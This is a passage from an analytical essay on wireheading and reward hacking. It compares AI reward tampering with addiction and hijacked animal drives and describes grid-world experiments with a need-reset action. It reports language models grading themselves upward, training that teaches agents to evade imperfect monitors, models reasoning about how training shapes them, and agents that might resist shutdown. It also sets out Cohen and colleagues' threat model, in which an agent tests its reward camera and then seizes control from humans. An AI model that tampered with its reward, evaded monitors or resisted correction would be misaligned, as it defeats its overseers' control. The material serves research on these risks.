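Tolerance is another difference. In the model of Keramati and colleagues, cocaine raises the level that an animal tries to maintain, so the same dose achieves less. An ordinary reinforcement learner has no such level, so it never becomes sated, and the millionth reward of 1 counts as much as the first. Tomasik argues that a reinforcement learner without boredom or diminishing returns may keep using one source of reward until it dies of exhaustion. Olds's rats, which pressed non-stop for a day to stimulate their brains, came closer to this than the rats that regulated their cocaine intake.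 Stimulation by electrode is therefore the closest biological match for wireheading, although it is also the least natural of the cases.

Addiction usually conflicts with other things a person cares about. People give up drugs for their families or their jobs, and sometimes for vouchers worth a few dollars. A machine that maximises a single reward has no other aims that could give it a reason to stop. If its reward can't go above 1 and tampering already provides 1, no alternative can give it more.

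However, a designer can correct a machine in ways that a doctor cannot correct a patient. The designer can remove the shortcut, repair the reward function or restore a copy saved before the failure began. In Africa and Ting's experiment, separating the grade from the reward was enough to remove the extra inflation. More training with the same reward is less promising. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning did not correct such failures in simple test environments. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that it can make an agent better at avoiding an imperfect monitor. Evolution can also correct a weakness for a common drug, as Tomasik notes, but only over many generations.

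### Would a capable agent refuse?

A person who has never taken heroin can believe that it would feel better than anything else in life and still decline it. Hibbard reasons this way about methamphetamine. He expects that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and the people close to him, and because he values them now, he considers that bad. If machines can make the same judgement, greater intelligence should make them less likely to wirehead.

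Someone who declines ordinary heroin may still care only about pleasure, because the drug can reduce their total pleasure over time. If heroin brought 10 units of pleasure today and took away 1 on each of the next 30 days, the total would be −20. A better test of whether they care about anything else is to offer them a lifelong supply with no withdrawal or risk, or the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user a perfectly happy illusion.

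Tomasik explains why many people would still refuse. In one of his examples, a parent's utility is their own happiness plus half the happiness of each of two children. If all three are at 10, the total is 20. If the machine raises the parent's happiness to 15 but the neglected children fall to 2 each, the total drops to 15 + 1 + 1 = 17, so the parent refuses. But if the machine could raise the parent's happiness above 18, the same calculation would favour plugging in, so caring about other things protects an agent only while the machine's reward is too small to outweigh them.

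In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro similarly argued that a capable machine would try to preserve its goals, because a future version with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones, and that it would guard against counterfeit reward for the same reason. He knew that less capable systems could fail to do this. In Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980 to discover useful rules, one rule gained a high rating by listing itself as a creator of other successful rules. Tomasik thinks most agents will be either too simple to know how to wirehead or clever enough not to want to, though he calls the argument speculative.

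In a 2022 essay, the AI researcher Alex Turner rejects the assumption that a trained agent pursues reward. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these need not include any thought of reward. On this view, someone who has never taken heroin declines it partly because it has not shaped what they want. Similarly, an agent that has earned its reward by collecting rubbish may aim to collect rubbish and not to press the button that delivers the reward.

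A simple learner shows how much depends on whether the agent ever tries the shortcut. Suppose it chooses between tampering, with probability p, and honest work. In a common training method, the average push towards tampering is proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (reward from tampering − reward from honest work)

If tampering earns a reward of 1 and honest work earns 0.5, the push toward tampering is 0.125 when the agent tampers half the time, but only about 0.0005 when it tampers once in a thousand tries. If it never tampers, there is no push, however large the reward. Africa and Ting's models were very likely to try the shortcut, since any grade they wrote might happen to be high. But an agent could go through all of training without discovering a shortcut that takes a long, unusual series of steps.

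Other researchers expect capable agents to seek out wireheading. Everitt and Hutter (2016) hold that reinforcement learning doesn't work well for generally intelligent agents because they have an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor. Yampolskiy surveyed the proposed solutions in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013) and concluded that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for rational machines that improve themselves.

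Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made the most detailed case for this side in 2022. They consider an advanced agent that must work out from experience what its reward depends on. Suppose a screen displays a number that reflects how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's past experience fits two explanations equally well. Reward might depend on the state of the world, or only on what the camera sees. The agent can find out which is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

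The agent risks little reward by running the test. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 a step, 1,000 steps remain, and a failed test loses one step's reward. If only the camera matters, finding this out would gain the agent about 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. The test is therefore worth running even if the agent thinks that explanation has a 0.5% chance of being true, because the expected gain is 0.005 × 200 = 1, which is more than 0.8. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent with control of its reward would then have a reason to take resources and control away from the people who might interfere.

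Hibbard's refusal doesn't answer this argument, because the two sides assume different agents. Cohen and colleagues assume an agent that plans to maximise the reward it will receive, whatever that turns out to be. Hibbard and Omohundro assume one that already values particular things in the world. Which kind of agent training produces is an empirical question. The o3 results count against a strong version of Turner's view, because late in training the model's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. But the experiment gave the model no opportunity to take over the grader, so the results don't confirm Cohen and colleagues' prediction either.

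Some models may already be able to make the kind of judgement Hibbard describes. Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions during training will shape its later behaviour. A person who foresees that heroin would change their values has a reason to decline it, and a model that foresees a change in its goals might have the same reason to avoid a reward that would cause it. It might equally have a reason to resist correction, like the program that walks around the human to keep collecting rocks.

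The person who declines heroin also has the advantage of never having taken it. A language model, by contrast, receives reward from graders many times before it gets a chance to tamper. Turner's argument still applies if that experience has mostly strengthened honest work. But if it has strengthened attention to the grader, the model is more like a smoker who gains free access to cigarettes than someone who has never tried a drug.

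## Do animal-like needs protect a machine from wireheading?

No amount of reward satisfies an ordinary reinforcement learner, so some researchers propose giving machines needs that can be satisfied, like an animal's hunger.

### Needs that can be satisfied

In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) argues that a machine has less reason to do anything extreme when its goals have a comfortable range, such as a full but not overfull stomach. Once it is within that range, more of the same thing is useless or harmful. Having several needs should also help, since extra food can't make up for a lack of water. Pihlakas built a set of simulated worlds on these principles and expects reward hacking to be impossible in them, because the scoring penalises excess and favours balance.

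Standard learning programs did badly in these worlds, which suggests that a safer goal may also be harder to learn. When more food was always better, a method called DQN scored 19.9, matching a program with handwritten rules. When the program had to keep its food level within a range, DQN scored about −91, no better than random actions, while the handwritten rules scored 8.2.

A limited goal can still lead to extreme effort. A machine whose goal is to keep exactly 100 paperclips in a bin might keep adding guards and walls, because each one makes theft slightly less likely. Other needs would compete for its time, but it could build a second machine to do the guarding.

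In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) argued that an intelligent machine should have self-preservation as a goal of its own, as living things do. They suggested using soft robotics to build machines that regulate their own bodies and so might care about what they do.

The limit on reward, which Metoyer's experiment tested, reduces what a machine can gain by cheating. A body that can fail could instead make cheating harmful to the machine.

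### Three needs and a reset action

Metoyer trained programs in two grid worlds with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. In DoorKey, a program has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Success earns almost 1 point if the program is quick and as little as 0.1 if it is slow.

The programs' needs to explore, to grasp and to open each started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and grew a little with every step. A new view reduced the need to explore by 0.1, picking up the key removed the need to grasp, and opening the door removed the need to open. Rewards were calculated with the squared version of the drive-reduction formula, so the programs gained reward when a need was relieved and lost reward as needs grew.

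One of the seven actions normally did nothing. For some programs, Metoyer made it reset all three needs to zero, which is a form of input tampering.

The reset action looks like an endless supply of reward, but it can't be. The relief in an episode adds up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − final drive

In the total, every drive value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these values cancel. The starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and the final drive can't be less than zero. No behaviour can therefore produce a total reward from relief above 0.75, however often the program resets its needs.

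For example, a first reset at the start of an episode gives a reward of 0.75. If each need then grows by 1/160 per step, it reaches 0.1 after 16 steps, and the drive is 3 × 0.1² = 0.03. A second reset gives a reward of 0.03, which only offsets the 0.03 the program lost while its needs were growing.

Solving the maze earns much more reward. A typical DoorKey maze takes at least 17 steps to solve, and solving it in 17 earns about 0.98 for the task. A program that resets its needs once and then takes the shortest route gets about 1.7 in total, while one that never solves the maze gets at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each world and found that, wherever the reset action was available, the best route tested included one or two resets, still solved the maze, and was worth at least 1.46, even with later rewards discounted.

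### Satisfied programs that solve nothing

Metoyer ran the DoorKey experiment with two rates of need growth, each with and without normalisation, a routine step that rescales the learning signals in each batch to a standard size.

| World and settings | Runs that solved it without the reset action | Runs that solved it with the reset action |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, slow growth, normalised | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
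| DoorKey, slow growth, not normalised | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, fast growth, normalised | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, fast growth, not normalised | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, slow growth, normalised | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The 78 DoorKey programs that failed with the reset action chose among their seven actions almost at random, unlike Olds's rats, which pressed frantically. When their needs grew slowly, the programs used the reset action on 6% to 10% of steps, less than the 14% expected by chance. They usually picked up the key but seldom opened the door. Meanwhile, their needs stayed low, and they collected 93% to 96% of the maximum possible relief.

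Metoyer also trained programs on the task reward alone. With normalisation, 11 of 20 solved DoorKey. Adding slowly growing needs raised this to all 20, but adding the reset action as well cut it to 1. The needs helped the programs learn, but not when the programs could satisfy them simply by using the reset action. Without normalisation, no program learned DoorKey from the task reward alone, so that comparison provides no evidence about the reset action.

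A large enough penalty for each reset fixed the problem. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 programs solved DoorKey, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did. A program that acts at random presses about 91 times in a full episode. At 0.1 per press, its penalties total 9.1, far more than the 0.75 it can gain from relief, so acting at random is no longer worthwhile.

Metoyer registered 23 hypotheses in advance, and 9 failed. One of the failed hypotheses was that at a price of 0.1, about 17 of 20 programs would keep pressing and only 3 would solve the maze. Instead, 7 kept pressing at least once per episode, and all 20 solved it.

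Other failed predictions concerned a form of reward hacking in which programs without a reset action repeatedly drop the key and pick it up again for relief. No DoorKey program did this persistently when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 18 of 20 did when they grew by 1/30. Metoyer expected the same in KeyCorridor, but no program there kept it up. A formula also predicted that giving the future less weight would leave at most 2 of 10 programs doing this, but 7 did, as many as before.

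### A failure of the learner

Ring and Orseau's ideal agent enters its delusion box because no other action yields as much reward. An ideal agent in Metoyer's mazes would reset its needs once or twice and then solve the maze. Metoyer calculated that, in a simplified maze, resetting improved the best possible total by only 0.012 when needs grew slowly and 0.048 when they grew fast. The programs still failed, even though the reward gave them almost no reason to tamper and a strong reason to finish.

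Programs that kept picking up the key also lost between 1.3 and 1.5 per episode at the fastest rate of need growth, because their other two needs rose almost to the maximum. The repeated pick-ups happened without any reset action, so needs that can be satisfied don't prevent reward hacking in general, regardless of what happens in Pihlakas's worlds.

Metoyer suggests that a nearly random program with a reset action already gets most of the available relief, so it can learn little more from the relief signal except when to use the reset. The task reward is larger but rare, and frequent bursts of relief may obscure it. Metoyer did not test this explanation, but the training records fit it. Of the 80 DoorKey programs with a reset action, 79 reached the goal at least once, half of them within about 27,000 of their 2 million training steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had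 begun to learn the task. Metoyer had expected at least 20% of them to learn it and then lose it, and changed the explanation when fewer did.

A better learner might therefore avoid the problem. Metoyer used one learning method with nearly the same settings throughout and did not test whether more exploration or a larger network would help. The cap holds for any sequence of needs, true or false, but not for an agent that can rewrite the reward formula.

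### What the experiment leaves out

The needs in Metoyer's programs are only numbers used in the reward formula. Unlike hunger, they don't track an energy supply, so a program that resets them can act for all 640 steps and then start again unharmed. An animal whose hunger signal is blocked keeps using energy and eventually starves.

Chen and Chen (2026) make a similar distinction in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*. They call an artificial system precarious only if it regulates conditions that its own continued existence or capacity depends on. By this definition, a robot that acts on its hunger but works just as well when the hunger goes unmet isn't precarious, and neither are Metoyer's programs. The experiment is good evidence that limiting reward isn't enough to protect a learner, but it doesn't show whether a vulnerable body would be enough.

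### Agents that can die

Several recent experiments use agents with more at stake. In one of Yoshida and Man's worlds, an agent whose energy falls too low can't move until its partner feeds it, and if its energy falls further, the episode ends. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026), an agent searches a grid for food and water and dies if it gets too hungry, thirsty or short of oxygen. Drinking puts it underwater, so it has to relieve its thirst without suffocating. Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, compare how often similar agents survive with and without a more accurate reading of whichever need seems most urgent. These two studies test which bodily signals an agent should attend to, not whether it would fake them.

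Language models can also play characters that die. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), two agents controlled by a model were running out of energy and could attack each other or share. GPT-4o agents attacked in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the prompt described the situation as a game. Claude Sonnet 4 agents never attacked. The percentages are consistent with six trials per condition, so they are very rough. The character's death does no damage to the model, and the effect of calling the situation a game suggests that GPT-4o was responding to how the prompt described the danger.

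Chen and Chen's own agent comes closer to having a life to lose. It starts with 350 units of health, which can only fall, and its death is final. It answers or refuses requests from simulated partners, and can ask them to protect it from damage. Its reward depends on changes in its life expectancy. When Chen and Chen let damage accumulate, the agent's choice of words affected its survival. When they reset its body, its words still influenced its partners but not its survival.

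A learner that can die does not necessarily have a reason to avoid death. An agent that resets all its needs at the first step has earned the full 0.75 from relief, and surviving another thousand steps adds nothing. Yoshida and Man's simplest experiment shows the same problem. One agent could either eat or pass food to a partner, and the episode ended for both if either went hungry for ten steps in a row. The agent seldom passed any food, even when it could see that its partner was hungry. It learned to share only when the partner's hunger counted as part of its own drive. Chen and Chen avoid this problem by making the agent's drive greatest at death.

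In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani, Damasio and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard for mortality. A mortal agent must face states from which nobody will restore it, whereas an ordinary training episode ends with a restart. Yoshida and Man's agents don't meet this standard, although Chen and Chen count them as precarious. Christov-Moore and colleagues hope that vulnerable agents will come to care for others. They admit that an agent with a drive to survive might resist being shut down, but think a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. If they are wrong, giving a machine a vulnerable body would replace wireheading with a worse problem.

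### What a fair test would need

To test whether precariousness protects against wireheading, researchers would need an agent that dies when its energy runs out and whose reward depends on a gauge of that energy. Tampering would change the gauge without changing the energy. Experiments so far have tested the other combinations of these features, but not this one.

| | Agent can't fake the reading | Agent can fake the reading |
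|---|---|---|
| Running out is harmless | Metoyer, without the reset action | Metoyer, with the reset action |
| Running out is fatal | Yoshida and Man; Chen and Chen | Not tested in these experiments |

The time between tampering and harm would also matter. Metoyer's programs multiply a reward's value by 0.99 for each step of delay, so a reward lost 500 steps from now counts for less than 1% of its value (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). Such an agent might avoid quick starvation but ignore slow starvation, so a test with only one delay could mislead.

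The researchers would have to decide how the agent finds out that tampering is deadly, since an agent that dies for good can't learn from its death. They could restart the agent and let it keep what it has learned, which is closer to evolution over generations than to learning within one life. Or they could build the knowledge in, as Chen and Chen did by giving their agent a model of how damage affects its body. If an agent with built-in knowledge resisted tampering, the reason might be that knowledge rather than its vulnerability.

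The most important comparison would be with an agent that can't die but receives a penalty for tampering equal to what the mortal agent would lose. Metoyer's programs had no bodies to protect, and a penalty of 0.1 per press was enough to make all of them solve the maze. If the immortal agent's penalty worked as well as the threat of death, the protection would come from the loss that follows tampering, whether a body or a designer imposed it.

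## Are intrinsic purposes as easy to exploit as designed ones?

If a designer's penalty could protect a machine as well as the threat of death protects an organism, a purpose's origin might not affect its robustness. Philosophers disagree about where purposes come from, and so about what goes wrong when something hijacks a drive.

### Three accounts of purpose

Aristotle observed that a wooden bed burns as wood, not as a bed. In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) uses the example to contrast an oak, which grows and reproduces because of what it is, with a bed, which is for sleeping on only because people make it and use it that way. Fourie puts AI systems in the same category as the bed.

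The philosopher Hans Jonas traced purposes like the oak's to metabolism. A living body must keep replacing its own material or die, so it has a stake in what happens to it. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-production autopoiesis. *The Enactive Approach to Habits* (Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese, 2019) sets out the conditions that later writers in this tradition require. An organism's processes must support each other, as the heart pumps blood to the tissues that keep the heart working. They must also be precarious, meaning that each would stop without the rest. In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo added adaptivity, an organism's ability to regulate itself in relation to the limits of survival. Without adaptivity, every situation an organism survived would be equally good for it.

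On this account, a drive is part of how an organism stays within those limits. When something hijacks the drive, the organism keeps regulating itself, but in a way that no longer helps it survive. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio developed the idea into a theory of biological function, in which a part's function is whatever it contributes to the organisation that maintains it. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, agree that an organism's purposes come from inside it, but object that Moreno and Mossio treat agency as something life simply has, without explaining how it could emerge gradually.

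The reed warbler is a difficult case for this account because neither feeding a cuckoo nor feeding its own chicks helps the warbler itself survive. In 2011 Cristian Saborido, Mossio and Moreno proposed that parents and offspring belong to one longer-lasting organisation, which would explain why raising a cuckoo is a failure.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in 1984 that a trait's purpose is whatever its earlier versions did that caused them to spread. Most sperm never reach an egg, but their function is still to fertilise one, since sperm exist today only because some earlier ones succeeded. On this view, selection preserved a drive because it brought ancestors some benefit, and a hijacked drive runs without producing that benefit. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama note that most theories that explain meaning through biological norms still rely on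 selection, and they propose self-maintenance as the basis instead.

The two accounts differ on a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of a man. The copy has no ancestors, so on Millikan's account its hunger has no function and nothing can hijack it. On the self-maintenance account, the copy needs food from its first moment. Real animals have both a body to maintain and a history of selection, and a full explanation of their drives may need both. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that if reward comes from homeostatic set points, and set points come from evolution, then a theory of goals also has to explain that evolution.

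Daniel Dennett held that purposes depend on interpretation. In a 1987 essay he described a vending machine that accepts American quarters. If it accepts a worthless metal disc, it has made a mistake. But if its owner moves it to Panama, where people use a coin of the same size and weight, accepting that coin is correct, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett also imagined someone who builds a robot to guard their frozen body for centuries. However cleverly the robot plans, its purposes derive from its maker's. He argued that people are in the same position because they are artefacts of evolution, with bodies that evolved to preserve their genes.

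For Dennett, a drive is a pattern in behaviour that observers can best explain by saying the animal wants something. When the drive is hijacked, the earlier explanation no longer fits. If the new situation lasts, there may be no further fact that settles whether the animal is still making a mistake or has acquired a new purpose.

| Case | Self-maintenance | History of selection | Interpretation |
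|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry mouse drinks saccharin | Failure | Failure | Failure, given how hunger usually works |
| Warbler feeds a cuckoo | Failure only if offspring count as part of the organisation | Failure | Failure, given how parental care usually works |
| Language model inflates its own grades for reward | No failure of its own | No failure, since training favoured high grades | Failure, given what its designers wanted |

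### The parity argument

The ease of hijacking suggests an argument that intrinsic purposes have no advantage over designed ones:

1. If anything has an intrinsic purpose, biological drives such as hunger do.
2. An animal can't directly detect whether it is achieving that purpose, so its drive responds to a proxy.
3. Something else can supply the proxy without the benefit, and the drive then follows the proxy.
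4. Designed purposes fail in the same way, because a machine pursues its designer's goal through a reward or some other measurement.
5. If intrinsic purposes were especially robust, biological drives would be harder to redirect than comparable designed goals.
6. Biological drives are not harder to redirect.

Therefore, having an intrinsic purpose gives a system no special protection against exploitation.

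John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that any system that rewards or selects by an imperfect measure of its goal is at risk of failure if there are ways to raise the measure without serving the goal. Their title refers to Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid for dead rats and later for rat tails. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some residents bred rats for the bounty. An imperfect measure is almost unavoidable, since no system can observe a complex goal directly or anticipate every future situation. In addiction, the measure is dopamine, which a drug can raise even though no part of the brain intends to cheat.

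This supports the first four premises but not the claim that biological drives are as easy to redirect as designed goals. John and colleagues stress that such failures are often partial. They also argue that a proxy drifts less from its goal when selection acts on the system that uses it. Selection has acted on animal brains for hundreds of millions of years, so their theory gives some reason to expect hunger to be more robust than a newly written reward function.

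Hibbard likens mammals' reward signals to an AI's utility function, and discusses addictive drugs alongside the danger that this function could become corrupted. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) argues that neither people nor AI systems choose what drives them. A person can decide not to eat a cookie but can't decide whether to want it. This doesn't make human purposes less intrinsic, though, because people can have needs, such as the need for oxygen, that they didn't choose and nobody assigned to them.

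The sixth premise is the argument's weak point. Saccharin, cuckoos and cocaine show that biological drives can be redirected, and programs that tamper with their rewards show that designed goals can be too, but these examples don't show that both are equally easy to redirect.

Even a sound version of the argument would show only that intrinsic purposes are no more robust than designed ones, not that they are no more genuine. Dennett addresses whether purposes are genuine, while John and colleagues address how they fail. Someone could accept Dennett's view and still think that evolved drives are harder to exploit because evolution has tested them for longer.

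### Whose mistake is it?

Defenders of the self-maintenance account can object that it makes no sense to compare hijacked biological drives with reward tampering in machines. On their view, only a system with norms of its own can itself go wrong, and a jammed water clock is wrong only by its owner's standard. An animal that drinks saccharin and a program that tampers with its reward would then have nothing important in common.

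This objection is a reason to think that intrinsic purposes are more genuine, but it can't show that they are harder to exploit. If only systems with their own norms can go astray, then intrinsic purposes are the only ones that anyone can exploit. The objection also changes little in practice, because a self-driving car that feeds itself a false location still fails to get its passengers home, even if it violates no norm of its own.

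### The end behind the proxy

Another reply is that hijacking exploits only the proxy and doesn't change the purpose. Someone who drinks a diet soda still needs energy, and a warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick still has a drive that evolved for raising warblers.

A designer can say the same about a machine. When the program in the grid of rocks and diamonds flips a switch to earn more points, its designer still wants diamonds. The designer's purpose doesn't stop the program from flipping the switch, so an unchanged purpose isn't enough to make a system robust.

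An animal that drinks saccharin is still short of energy, and its body can keep signalling the shortage, whereas the wish for diamonds belongs to the designer and may have no effect on the program at all. The body's signals help the animal only if they can change its behaviour, and a machine could have the same advantage if its designer gave it a second, independent way to check its work.

### Many signals instead of one

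Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues more fully that such extra signals make living things robust. He starts from autopoiesis, which requires an organism to take in resources and avoid whatever would interrupt its self-production. Organisms would not survive long if death were their only signal of harm. They have therefore evolved what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before natural selection eliminates the organism. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous.

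Vicarious selectors are proxies, and Heylighen accepts that they make mistakes, as when an animal eats a sweet but poisonous fruit. But he argues that an organism has many of them, working at different levels and over different periods, and that they never add up to a single score. If one favours something extreme, others usually counteract it.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) points out that an animal regulates its salt intake through taste, internal signals related to swallowing, and detectors that measure the concentration of its blood. *Desire homuncularism* makes a similar point about organisations. If a company pursues only profit, someone can fool it by changing the numbers in a spreadsheet, but they would have to fool each member of a volunteer club because the club's goals come from its members' various motives.

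Suppose a fake passes any one check 10% of the time. If an animal responds only to something that passes three independent checks, the fake succeeds 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. But if all three results feed into one signal that a drug can raise directly, the number of checks doesn't matter.

Heylighen disagrees with John and colleagues about whether the brain has such a signal. Heylighen says the selectors act locally and nothing combines them. John and colleagues argue that a system which chooses consistently has to rank its options, which implies a single scale. They also cite research that describes dopamine as a summary of inputs from across the brain. Addictive drugs fit their view better, since a drug that resembles no food or mate can compete with both. Heylighen's view fits saccharin better, because mice that find it sweet still prefer sugar.

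Machines can have several signals too, but this doesn't always protect them. Metoyer's programs had three needs, but one action reset them all. *Desire homuncularism* suggests that what matters is how a system's goals depend on its parts, and that a non-biological system could in principle have the right structure. If so, the protection comes from that structure and not from being alive.

### Repair by evolution and by training

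Heylighen also argues that natural selection removes organisms whose selectors systematically mislead them. Evolution has added to and refined proxies that were crude at first. Some cuckoo hosts have evolved better defences in this way.

Such repair is slow. Suppose 1% of a population inherits resistance to a false cue and leaves 10% more offspring than the rest. The ratio of resistant to susceptible individuals starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so resistant individuals reach half the population after

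ln 99 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 48 generations

At 25 years per generation, people would need about 1,200 years, or about 11,500 if resistance led to only 1% more offspring. Manufacturers can change a recipe in months. Selection also does little to reduce harm that comes after people have had their children, such as much of the harm from smoking.

Developers can retrain a program in days or weeks. Heylighen describes reinforcement learning as a faster form of the trial and error that underlies evolution, so he can't easily claim that only living things correct their proxies.

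Evolution has one advantage over training, because selection corrects a proxy by its actual effect on reproduction, which no animal can fake. In training, the correction depends on a measured reward that the program may have learned to fake, as Llama did when it graded its own summaries.

*Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) argues that a designed superintelligence would eventually learn to alter its own utility function and become inert, whereas evolving systems keep the goal of persisting because competition eliminates those that lose it. But eliminating systems that fail doesn't prevent new failures. Evolution produced Routtenberg and Lindy's rats, and some still starved while stimulating their brains. Developers can also eliminate failures by discarding programs that stop working.

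Heylighen is optimistic about today's language models. He thinks they have acquired preferences from people but have no inherent values, and so no drive for survival or power. Because they learn human values along with human knowledge, he expects them to favour ethically acceptable ways of reaching a goal. But he also warns that strong pressure to maximise one measure encourages shortcuts. Developers apply such pressure when they train models on automatically graded tasks. The AI Security Institute found rule-breaking in all five frontier models it tested, which supports his warning more than his optimism.

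### Danger that comes too late

An animal can die of its mistakes, unlike a machine with nothing at stake, but its drives can still be exploited because it cannot directly sense how close it is to death. The adaptivity that Di Paolo describes depends on proxies such as hunger and pain, and morphine can relieve pain without healing the injury.

A simulation by Matthew Egbert and Lola Cañamero (2014), which Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese describe, shows how a vulnerable body could help. It extended an earlier model in which an agent received no reward but formed habits as patterns of sensing and moving stabilised themselves. In the new version, the agent also sensed its blood sugar. In several trials, only habits that kept blood sugar within healthy limits lasted, apparently because a habit needs stable conditions to repeat itself. However, the agent sensed its real blood sugar, so the simulation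 doesn't show what would have happened if something had faked the reading.

Even real harm often comes too late to prevent the mistake. A smoker, for example, may not develop lung cancer for decades.

### Addiction as a habit that sustains itself

The psychiatrist Edward Levinstein, who published the first monograph on opioid addiction in 1877, noticed that even respectable patients would try to smuggle morphine into treatment. In *The Clinical Concept of Opioid Addiction Since 1877*, Schütz, Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese (2018) argue that the popular image of a hijacked brain explains this behaviour poorly. They report that patients tend to experience craving as their own drive rather than an alien force, though they admit that this is a clinical impression with little research behind it.

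Their alternative comes from enactivism, an approach to the mind that extends the idea of self-maintenance from bodies to habits. A habit lasts only as long as a person repeats it, and each repetition makes the next more likely. For example, coffee soon makes someone who always smokes with it want a cigarette. A habit is therefore precarious and self-sustaining, somewhat like an organism.

Enactivists conclude that habits also create norms. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese imagine Alice, a professional cellist who climbs mountains. Each activity involves many habits and has its own standards of good and bad. A hard climb can be good for her as a climber but bad for her as a cellist if it injures her hand. Survival alone can't settle such conflicts, because she could live without either activity.

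Addiction makes this view harder to defend. If whatever sustains a habit is good by that habit's own standard, then finding the next dose is good by the addiction's standard, and drug-seeking would be an intrinsic purpose, just as playing the cello is.

Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese reply that habits don't exist in isolation. They define a bad habit as one that is good for its own continuation but harms a person's well-being, because it consistently overrules other habits and actions that the situation calls for. Online gaming becomes a bad habit when it regularly displaces homework and time with friends. In an extreme case, a player died of exhaustion after playing continuously for two days. Addiction also narrows what a person notices, so a nightclub that once offered music and new people becomes a place to buy drugs.

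This definition depends heavily on what counts as well-being. Caring for a newborn also overrules most of a parent's other habits for months, and few people would call it a bad habit. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese connect well-being with how well the parts of a person's life fit together. But an addiction that had displaced every other habit would leave a life with little conflict in it. They can answer that such a life is too narrow, but then they need a reason to value breadth, and the fact that habits sustain themselves isn't one. They acknowledge unclear cases, such as a wine lover whose friendships and identity depend on a habit that is damaging her health.

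They also suggest that treatment should reorganise a person's whole way of life, and cite a study in which 67% of smokers were abstinent a year after taking psilocybin alongside cognitive behavioural therapy. But that study had only 15 participants and no control group, so it can't show that psilocybin caused the improvement, or that it did so by reorganising their habits.

If the enactive account is correct, the problem is worse than the parity argument implies. A drug can both exploit an existing purpose and create a new one, which the person then protects. Enactivists could avoid this conclusion by denying that habits create norms, but then neither the addict's drug-seeking nor Alice's music would have an intrinsic purpose.

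### Easy to redirect, hard to stop

Changing the destination in a car's navigation system takes a few seconds. The system will then route around closed roads to reach the wrong address, because the change didn't affect its ability to plan a route.

A hijacked drive can be persistent for the same reason. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, define intelligence as "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it", a definition they attribute to William James. An addicted person can use that flexibility to get a drug. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese mention people who try to smoke undetected on a long flight. Zautra (2015), in *Embodiment, Interaction, and Experience*, describes someone willing to cycle more than 20 miles at 110°F (43°C) if there is no other way to get drugs.

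Maiese (2024) reports in *Addiction, Autonomy, and Self-Insight* that some enactivists describe addictive habits as too rigid, which seems to conflict with these examples. Both descriptions can be true if the goal is rigid but the means are flexible. Maiese adds that addiction can crowd out a person's other commitments and weaken their self-understanding, which would make the goal harder to reconsider.

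A hijacked drive can also persist because the need behind it remains unmet, as with saccharin, or because each dose increases that need, as may happen with cocaine.

Not every hijacked system is persistent. Gull chicks lost interest in a model they had seen too often, and most of Metoyer's programs with a reset action behaved almost at random. Even in addiction, vouchers and changed circumstances help many people stop.

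Designed purposes can also be persistent. Fourie explains this with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which concerns what a thing must have to achieve a given end. A saw needs to be hard in order to cut wood, although nobody wants hardness for its own sake. In the same way, an AI system that pursues almost any long-term goal will need to acquire resources and keep running, even though the goal came from somebody else. *Desire homuncularism* predicts that a system with something at stake is more likely to fight for its goals. If Fourie is right, a system could resist interference without having anything at stake.

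An addict's determination is poor evidence that intrinsic purposes are robust. It shows that a drive can overcome obstacles, but not how easily a false cue can redirect it. Greater intelligence could help a system detect false cues, and also help it pursue any it fails to detect.

### What a common measure would need

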